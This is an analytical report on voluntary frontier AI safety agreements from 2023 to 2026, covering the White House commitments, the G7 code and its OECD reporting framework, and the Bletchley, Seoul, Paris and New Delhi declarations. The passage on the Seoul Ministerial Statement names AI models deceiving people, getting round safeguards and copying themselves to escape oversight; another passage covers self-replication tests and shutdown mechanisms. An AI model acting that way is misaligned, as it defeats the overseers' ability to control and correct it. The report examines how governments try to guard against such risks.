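# Frontier AI safety agreements between partner governments in 2023 and 2024, and what they have produced

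## How governments came to seek shared AI safety commitments in 2023

In 2023 and 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, the other members of the G7 and a few partners (chiefly the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) made non-binding agreements on the safety of the most advanced AI. Some were declarations that leaders endorsed at summits. Others were promises that governments obtained from companies, or working arrangements between the public bodies that test AI models.

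Their common subject was frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November, defined it as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one a few years later. In October 2023 the term covered mainly very large neural networks of the kind behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* forecast that the next frontier models would come from the few companies with the resources to build them.

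### The harms in view and the case for acting together

British ministers singled out two risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse meant that criminals or terrorists might use a model to help with a cyber-attack, a biological weapon or an attack on critical systems. Loss of control meant that an advanced system might act on its own in ways nobody intended. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described loss of control as the most unlikely and most extreme case, and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

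Ministers left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs mostly to other international bodies. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported criticism that these harms should come first, because they were already happening and the catastrophic ones were speculative. The discussions at Bletchley partly supported the critics. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records that the group on loss of control described existing systems as relatively easy to control, because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. Governments were preparing for models that did not exist yet, which helps to explain why they sought promises before laws. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

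One reason for governments to act together was that a handful of countries build frontier AI models, while people in nearly all countries use them. "No country can do this alone", said the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). In 2023 the United States produced 61 top-tier models and China 15, according to figures relayed by Fudan University. Production was still concentrated in 2025, when the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, France and Canada one each, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies alone built 87 of that year's 95 notable models. These figures show the concentration only roughly, because "notable" is a looser category than "frontier" and the list behind the counts is hand-picked.

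A government outside the few countries that produce frontier models can regulate what companies sell on its territory, but it has little say over how a foreign company trains a model, how well the company protects it from theft, or whether anyone independent examines it before release. Sunak also argued that only the companies making the models were testing them, and that because those companies were racing one another, governments should not rely on them to check their own work.

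This argument was weaker for the United States than for its partners, because most of the leading AI companies in 2023 were American. A US statute could have covered those companies, but Congress had not passed one. Neither Washington nor its allies could bind Chinese developers, whether by domestic law or by an agreement among themselves. Sunak invited China to Bletchley for this reason, despite domestic objections, but most of the narrower agreements that followed left China out.

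### The White House commitments

The push began with companies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, where they made eight voluntary commitments, that is, public promises that no law obliged them to make or keep. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies undertook to:

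1. test models by red-teaming (staged attacks that look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards), using outside experts as well as their own staff;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that contains everything the model can do;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
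5. develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and proper uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The list is wider than the British pair of harms, and the last item is hardly a safety measure. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which the White House illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. The wording leaves it unclear whether that frontier is fixed as of July 2023 or advances with each release. If it is fixed, those commitments cover most large models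 released since then, but if it advances, they don't cover a new model that is only as good as a rival's.

Even so, the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models, as Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Officials described the promises as a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Some of the newcomers were better known for chips or business software than for frontier models, so the promises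 about particular models applied less to them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The administration presented the commitments as the start of an international effort from the first day. The fact sheet of 21 July, preserved in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists twenty governments that American officials had already consulted: the other six members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), the Netherlands, six countries in Asia and the Pacific (South Korea, Singapore, India, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand), three in Latin America (Mexico, Brazil and Chile), two in Africa (Nigeria and Kenya), and Israel and the United Arab Emirates. In it, the administration also pledges to work with allies on "a strong international framework" and links the commitments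 to Japan's leadership of the G7 talks on AI and to the planned British summit. None of the twenty governments signed anything, and Michael Depp, also of CNAS, found it conspicuous that after these consultations no other country had yet obtained similar promises.

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the secretary of state to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those of the American companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The companies' promises predated the order and did not depend on it.

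### AI safety institutes

Promises to test AI models depend on someone being competent to test them. Sunak addressed this four days before Biden's order by announcing the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It grew out of a taskforce on which Britain had already spent £100 million, and its remit covered everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Sunak argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

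The British institute was a research body with no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It relied on companies' consent, and Sunak spoke of them having "trusted" Britain with privileged access. Within a week, the United States announced its own institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By July 2024 it had published draft guidelines on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By then American officials were also setting up a network of such institutes, hoping to agree on common, or at least compatible, safety tests. Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

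### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 leaders start the Hiroshima AI Process, their joint talks on advanced AI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies sign them |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 publishes a code of conduct for developers; Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration; a smaller group backs government testing of models before release |
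| 26–27 November 2023 | American and British cyber agencies publish joint guidelines for secure AI development |
| 1 April 2024 | The American and British governments sign a memorandum of understanding on AI safety testing |
| 17 May 2024 | An international group of scientists publishes an interim report on the safety of advanced AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit; leaders endorse the Seoul Declaration |
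| 26 July 2024 | The White House announces that Apple has signed its commitments |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens a treaty on AI for signature, the only binding text in this list |
| 20–21 November 2024 | The international network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |

### Six questions for comparing the agreements

Nearly everything in the table is non-binding, so that label does little to distinguish the entries. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides a better set of distinctions, drawn from political science and international law. It divides the legal character of an international arrangement into obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds its subjects, so others can judge their conduct by legal standards and seek legal remedies. Precision means that the rule unambiguously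 defines what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was expressly not binding but was moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues placed the Group of 7 in the bottom row of their scale, for arrangements that are low on every count, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power.

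Readers can apply this scheme to any of the agreements by asking six questions: who promises, to whom, what exactly, by when, who checks, and what follows a breach? Obligation depends on who has promised, who can hold them to it, and what happens if they fail. Precision depends on what is promised and by when. Delegation depends on who checks and on whether an outside body can rule on a breach. Precision and delegation matter most in combination. Abbott and colleagues observe that some provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance, and that where no court or agency can interpret a vague rule, the parties interpret it for themselves, much like the AI companies Sunak said should not mark their own homework.

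The questions concern an agreement's design, and a weakly designed agreement may still be useful. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could investigate whether more legalised rules work better. They also give an example of a vague rule working better than a precise one: drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. Compliance (whether conduct matches the promise) and effect (the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the promise) therefore each need their own evidence.

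In the third White House commitment, on model weights, each company made a promise only for itself. The White House convened the companies and published the text, but the promise has no named recipient, and the commitment itself gives no one, including the White House, a claim that a court would hear.

The commitment on model weights is more specific than most of the eight. Each company commits to limiting access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, running a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, and storing and using the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An auditor could verify the access rule, but the other measures are vaguer. The insider-threat programme need only match the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with lax security throughout could comply. The commitment also covers only unreleased weights.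 Under the shorter version in the fact sheet, companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and Scharre noted that an uncensored variant appeared online within a day.

The companies made the commitment "immediately", but it sets no date by which any of the measures must be in place and gives nobody the job of checking them. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) reported on the day they were announced that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Fist wanted some way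 for companies to prove that they had done enough, above all in security, where a measure can exist on paper without preventing theft. Researchers who later scored the companies had to work from public disclosures. The text attaches no consequence to a breach, which leaves bad publicity and political pressure as the means of enforcement.

On Abbott and colleagues' scale, then, the commitment has no legal obligation, moderate precision and no delegation. It also shows why complying with a commitment is poor evidence that the commitment changed anything. Training a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and Fist noted that the companies had an obvious financial reason to protect their models with or without a promise to the White House.

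## The G7 code of conduct and its company reports

The G7's code of conduct draws on the White House commitments and, like them, at first gave nobody the job of checking whether companies followed it. Governments later partly addressed this by asking an outside body to collect public reports from the companies.

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, when they directed their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. On 30 October they issued a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct with eleven actions for developers. Their joint statement used the word "welcome" for the texts, which does not oblige anyone to follow them (G7, 2023). The G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package containing the code on 1 December 2023 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI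 Process*).

In May 2024 Japan opened the process to other countries through a voluntary Friends Group. Members declare support for the process but do not commit to making their own companies follow the code. The group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group. An associated Partners' Community had 38 member companies and organisations, including CAIDP.

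### What the code requires of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that build the most advanced systems. It lists eleven actions that they "should" follow "in line with a risk-based approach", which leaves each organisation to decide how much effort a given risk deserves. The table pairs each of the six actions that bear most directly on severe harm with a question that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, put to companies in 2025.

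| Action | Operative words | What the OECD asked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" throughout a system's life | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
| 2 | "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities", and misuse, after release | How do you deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release? |
| 3 | "publicly report" abilities, limits and proper uses | Do you publish such reports, and what test results do they include? |
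| 4 | "work towards responsible information sharing" and reporting of incidents | How do you share information about vulnerabilities and incidents? |
| 5 | "develop, implement and disclose" policies on governance and risk | How does risk management fit into your governance, and when do you update your policies? |
| 6 | "invest in and implement robust security controls" | How do you protect unreleased model weights, and do you have a programme to detect insider threats? |

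The other five actions cover the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, developers should test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive hacking, copy themselves or train other models. The code is much vaguer about what developers should do with the results. None of the six actions has a deadline, a minimum standard or a risk threshold, meaning a preset level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back. The preamble says organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but each developer judges for itself which risks are substantial.

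The sixth action largely repeats the White House promise on model weights. Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for extending such commitments beyond the United States. Unlike the White House text, the code has no list of signatories. Governments wrote it for companies, but before 2025, companies that wanted to adopt it had no common place to say so.

### How the OECD collects reports

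On 15 March 2024, at Trento, G7 ministers called for ways to monitor how organisations that adopted the code were applying it, and the OECD took on the task. It tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*. None of the 20 came from France or Italy. The G7 kept their answers confidential to encourage candour and published only their comments on the questionnaire.

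Fourteen organisations wanted fewer repetitive questions and twelve wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked the OECD to explain terms including "advanced AI systems", "significant incidents" and "unreasonable risks". Leaving such terms unexplained is a real weakness, because a company that decides for itself which risks are unreasonable can almost always say it has avoided them.

The OECD opened the reporting framework to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had agreed to take part, with 15 April as the first deadline. Twelve of them had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

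The first form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections of mostly open questions, on topics ranging from risk assessment to the UN's development goals. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so its developers cannot report. The rule also excludes organisations from up to 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, even though these countries support the process.

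According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that a reporting organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not "assess or verify the substance". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form may appear under a "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. On paper, the OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information, acted inconsistently with its report or went more than a year without submitting a new one. Staff can identify a late report from its date, but they are unlikely to discover a false one unless a journalist, a rival or an employee alerts them.

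### What the first reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses 20 organisations' reports. Its main findings had already appeared in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which summarised the first 19 reports. All 19 organisations reported several layers of protection against risk, such as technical safeguards, internal procedures and monitoring. Larger companies concentrated on widespread harms, such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on the risks of their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents on their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to inform their clients privately. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies were ahead of the rest on watermarks and similar marks of origin.

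Apart from the finding about all 19, the summary gives its results as "many", "most" or "several", so a reader cannot tell how common any one practice is. The OECD (2025) nevertheless announced its full analysis by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Because the reports are unverified, they show only that developers say they are taking such steps. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also highlighted the companies' emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If a company adopted a practice because of EU law, little of the credit belongs to the G7 code.

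The most detailed outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one concentrated on specific models, and ten covered both. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other people's systems. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described staged attacks and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores.

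A company can complete the reporting form while giving very little information about an action, as Anthropic did for the sixth action, security. The OECD asked companies how they assess cyber risks, how they protect model weights and other secrets, how they manage vulnerabilities, how often they review their security, and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), answers all five questions with one sentence that refers readers to two sections of the company's website.

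That sentence links to something Anthropic has published on cybersecurity and insider threats. It does not specify who may handle the weights or how often anyone reviews the safeguards, and it does not include a yes or no answer to the question about insider threats. The answer still passes all the OECD's checks, since the company is in an eligible country, the field is filled in and the link works.

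The website may well give more detail. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for instance, describes three channels through which staff can raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. But Anthropic can rewrite its pages at any time, so someone comparing its reports from two years may find that both lead to the same current text.

OpenAI gave more thorough answers. Under the first action, which covers testing, its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its launch, some versions of it over several months. It also names the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as outside assessors. These details are specific enough to check. The answer omits what the testers found and whether their findings delayed or changed the release,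 and OpenAI, too, refers readers to its other publications for such details.

The length of a report did not reflect the company's importance. In a table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed 14 pages, and MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the closest public scrutiny may give less detail on the form because they prefer to direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

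### The 2026 revision and who now reports

The OECD launched a second version of the form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026. It replaces many of the open questions with tick-boxes, and respondents first say whether they develop models, build applications or use other people's systems. A company can now tick boxes to report that it limits access to model weights by role, keeps them in access-controlled storage and logs who uses them. It must then describe its main security measures in its own words. This makes it harder to skip a question by giving only a link, but companies with excellent and feeble controls can tick the same boxes.

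The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which plan and act with some autonomy, and on whether a government AI safety institute takes part in a company's tests. Nine pilot participants had requested a definition of "unreasonable" risk, but the OECD still leaves that to the companies. In answer to another new question, companies must say how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. The OECD suggests the promises that developers made at Seoul in 2024 as one model. Companies without formal thresholds may describe how they make decisions instead.

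The OECD (2026) wanted to reach "beyond large model developers", particularly to smaller firms, according to its launch announcement. Its list of published reports suggests that it succeeded. By 30 November 2026 the list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, with 25 filed in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Ten of the 19 organisations that first reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, were French, including the operator of the Paris metro.

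Few of the 44 are frontier developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly qualify, and all three reported in both years. Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere also train large models, so a generous count is six. Meta, xAI and the leading French developer, Mistral, have never reported, and no Chinese company is on the list.

Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had let more than a year pass without filing again. The OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations, including Mistral and Amazon, that had promised to complete the new form. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list.

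### Comparison, imitation and good writing

Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, welcomed the framework's common format for company reports in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), because it would help people compare measures for reducing risk and spread the good ones. For example, a bank choosing between two AI suppliers could compare their answers, and a new company could copy the procedures of established ones. Some participants told the OECD that filling in the form had helped them coordinate internally and work out who was responsible for what.

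These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from organisations that had chosen to take part, and better coordination inside a company does not necessarily make its models safer. The first reports were also hard to compare, since one company described a model where another described its ethics committee. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in its practices. They add that participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

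Nobody checks the substance of the reports, so the companies that describe their practices best have an advantage. A careful developer that writes tersely can look worse than a careless one with a good policy team, and a customer cannot tell from the reports alone which is which. CAIDP welcomed the reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

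Still, a published answer has some value even when nobody checks it at the time. If a company has stated publicly that it restricts access to its weights, a later whistleblower or investigator can compare that statement with what the company did, provided the statement is specific. OpenAI's answer on outside testers is specific enough for this, but Anthropic's sentence on security is not.

Bogen and colleagues want companies to say which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed, and suggest that governments consider good reports when they buy AI systems. Either change would give companies a reason to be specific. On the new form, the question about AI safety institutes already comes closest to doing this, because those public bodies can confirm or deny a company's answer.

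## Summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris

Two days after publishing their code for companies, the G7 members joined a larger group of governments at Bletchley Park, in southern England, for the first in a series of AI summits. There they endorsed a declaration, which states what governments themselves believe and intend but creates no legal duty. Several more declarations have followed, with very different signatories.

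| Text | Date | Governments behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 86 countries at first | Yes | Yes |
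| Paris Call, also called the Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Six to nine countries, depending on the list | No | No |

### How governments write a declaration

Officials negotiate the wording of a summit declaration beforehand, and governments do not vote on it. A government that cannot accept a sentence can ask for a change or, if that fails, keep its name off the declaration. A host that wants many names therefore has to settle for wording that the most reluctant government will accept. At Bletchley the countries agreed on the text on the first of the two days, so ministers presumably had little left to write.

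The verbs in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) show how much the governments took on. They state beliefs when they "recognise", "affirm" or "note" something, and they leave companies free to decline when they "encourage" them to act. The strongest verb is "resolve", which announces the governments' own intentions and occurs four times. "Commit" does not appear in the agreed text. The UK, which hosted the summit, used stronger language a day later in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which says the declaration "committed countries to further collaborate" on the science of AI risk.

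Qualifiers weaken the verbs further. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the Bletchley text, including in the central sentence on frontier AI, where governments resolve to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act" on its risks. The qualifier there applies only to acting, and each government decides for itself when action is appropriate, so a government can do nothing without breaching the commitment.

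### What 28 countries accepted at Bletchley

The declaration's claims about risk were bold for 2023. The United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the other signatories accepted that the most significant abilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the two risks that British ministers had singled out. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They also accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. Their definition of frontier AI included narrow systems with comparably dangerous abilities.

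The undertakings are much smaller. Governments agreed an agenda of identifying shared risks and building a common scientific understanding of them, and of building "respective risk-based policies", collaborating as appropriate and acknowledging that national approaches may differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to keep talking, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

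The only promise with a date was the next meeting, which took place. The governments' other promises to one another had no deadline, no measure of success, nobody assigned to check progress, and no consequence for failure. A country could satisfy the second agenda item with either a strict licensing law or a short policy paper.

The declaration gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. Governments encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities, but only in a "context-appropriate" way. Participants made firmer arrangements outside the declaration during the same two days. A smaller group of governments and companies backed testing before release, and participants agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI.

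Participants also raised ideas that went well beyond the declaration. The British government could record them in its Chair's Summary because it issued that document in its own name, without needing 28 other signatures. Several participants thought that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, creating "gates" that a model had to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users. One proposal was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants deferred all of these ideas to the summits in South Korea and France.

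### Two texts at Seoul, neither with China

The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, together with the EU, endorsed the first on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the second a day later. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. (New Zealand joined the Bletchley text as well that October.)

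Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, also reported that China was present but not part of the agreements.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains the leaders' declaration and an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. In the declaration, leaders treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. They support creating or expanding AI safety institutes, "strive to promote cooperation" between them, and support putting the G7 code into practice. They only "note" the promises that sixteen companies made at the same summit, so the declaration gives governments no role in enforcing them. The leaders also wrote of protecting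 "democratic values", a phrase absent from the Bletchley Declaration, which China had endorsed six months earlier.

The Ministerial Statement describes dangers more precisely than the Bletchley text does, and in enough detail for a laboratory to begin designing tests. Ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised such risks from models able or prone to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission.

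The ministers' own duties remained vague. They "recognize" their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations, but this wording does not commit them to act. Neither Seoul text contains the gates or the legal footing for company promises that participants raised at Bletchley.

### The promise to find shared risk thresholds

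One passage of the Ministerial Statement did have a deadline. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the abilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

Each part of that sentence weakens the commitment. Ministers had a plan to collaborate and an ambition to develop proposals that others would then consider. The UK government nevertheless announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", although the passage on thresholds does not contain the word "shared". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further and said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

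Suppose governments agreed that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it lets a chemistry student do work that normally takes a specialist. To apply that threshold, they would need a test that distinguishes such a model from a good textbook, a body to run the test, and a rule for what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The ministers planned to look for thresholds and the abilities that define them, but they made no promise about the rule. Even if they had found everything they were looking for, no government would have been obliged to keep a dangerous model off the market.

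The work itself was also difficult. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more evidence about some of the risks, and in 2024 the science of testing frontier models was still new. Governments had little political reason to hurry, because the companies had promised a day earlier to set their own thresholds before the same summit. The statement named no secretariat, working group or lead country to draft the proposals.

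The French summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Its final statement contained no thresholds or proposals for them. In a short passage on safety, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there. The statement did not mention the ministers' own promise.

The result that the British government had announced had still not appeared in late 2026. This is hard to call a breach, because officials who had exchanged a few drafts could claim to have developed proposals. The OECD's new reporting form leaves companies to explain how they set their own thresholds. In November 2026, governments and developers meeting in Paris again committed to *establishing* a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but they did not agree on any shared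 risk limits.

### Paris and New Delhi: wider agendas

France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to subjects other than safety, including jobs, energy use, access for poorer countries and the concentration of the AI market. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain, which had founded the first two AI safety institutes, did not sign it.

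The United States and Britain had different objections. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A redraft that satisfied one government might well have been less acceptable to the other.

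The next host, India, held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration. When it was published, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, by far the most of any summit in the series. The signatories made secure and trustworthy AI one of several priorities, alongside skills, economic growth and access to computing power, and described the declaration's initiatives as voluntary. They did not return to the thresholds. The declaration shows that the United States was still willing to sign a global text on AI, at least one that required little of American companies.

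### The Paris text of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a smaller meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. Governments published the resulting text under two names. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has "call" in its title but is called "this declaration" in its own text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same wording under the other name. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) combines both names and omits "verification", which the other two versions list among the areas that urgently need results. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that France also promoted a separate declaration on children and AI at the forum.

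The lists of signatories do not match either. The Prime Minister of Canada named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. The text was open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra governments, though both lists give 9 November as the signing date.

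Unlike the earlier declarations, this one has companies as parties, and its usual verb is "commit". Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to having mechanisms that can shut down the model operations they control, "including during training and internal use". This shutdown commitment is the most specific in the text, and it covers the period before release, when nobody outside the company would normally know that a model exists. An inspector could ask to see the mechanisms work, but the text sets no deadline for them and appoints no inspector.

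The promise on outside testing is far weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent bodies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second condition, a company that now gives testers a few days with a nearly finished model could continue to do so.

Governments and developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on how demanding each country's standards are, and it requires nothing where there are none. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. They favour rapid alerts about serious incidents, but commit only to exploring whether a permanent mechanism for such alerts would help. Governments also commit to offering whistleblowers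 secure and confidential channels.

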